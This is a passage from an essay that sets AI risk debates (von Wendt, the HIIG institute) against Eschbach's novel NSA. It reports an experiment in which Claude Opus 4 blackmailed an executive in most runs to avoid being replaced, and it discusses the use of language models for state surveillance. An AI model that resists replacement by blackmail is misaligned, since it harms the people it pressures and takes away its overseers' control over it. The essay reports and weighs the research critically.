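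The Berlin internet research institute HIIG took the other side in 2026, after the magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover on "deadly intelligence". The institute argued in a blog post that AI is something people develop, deploy and answer for, rather than a force of nature, and that the better question is whether society uses it responsibly. HIIG is right about who is to blame, but this doesn't answer von Wendt, because people also build and operate nuclear reactors, and a reactor can still do something that nobody in the control room wanted.

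Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives his concern some experimental support. Researchers put sixteen language models in charge of e-mail at an invented company. In one test, the e-mails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that a model can choose a harmful act that no user has requested, but it does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary work.

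There is evidence of deliberate misuse outside the laboratory, and some of it closely resembles *NSA*. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a warning system about Uyghurs and other people classed as high-risk. The proposed system would compare transport bookings with police records, the kind of data linkage Eschbach wanted to teach in the 1990s. OpenAI did not describe a working system.

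Language models also let a surveillance office do more with the data it already holds. The Stasi employed about 91,000 people in 1989, partly because people had to open the letters and listen to the calls. A language model can read and summarise messages at a tiny fraction of that cost, and it can search for irony, doubt or dissatisfaction, whereas older software looked for keywords. It will often be wrong, but its errors need not matter to a dictatorship, as with the food calculation in *NSA*.

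Eschbach's argument to Fuller about administrators concerned computers in general, but it applies to chatbots with little change. The company that runs a chatbot can usually read the conversations and can change the model's answers to a political question overnight, and users have no earlier version to compare them with. The argument concerns people with special rights over a machine, so it supports HIIG's emphasis more than von Wendt's. It would also apply to von Wendt's case if the company gave the model administrator rights, as firms now do when they let AI agents manage their servers. A mistake or a badly chosen goal could then affect every user's data, even if nobody had programmed a wish for power into the model.
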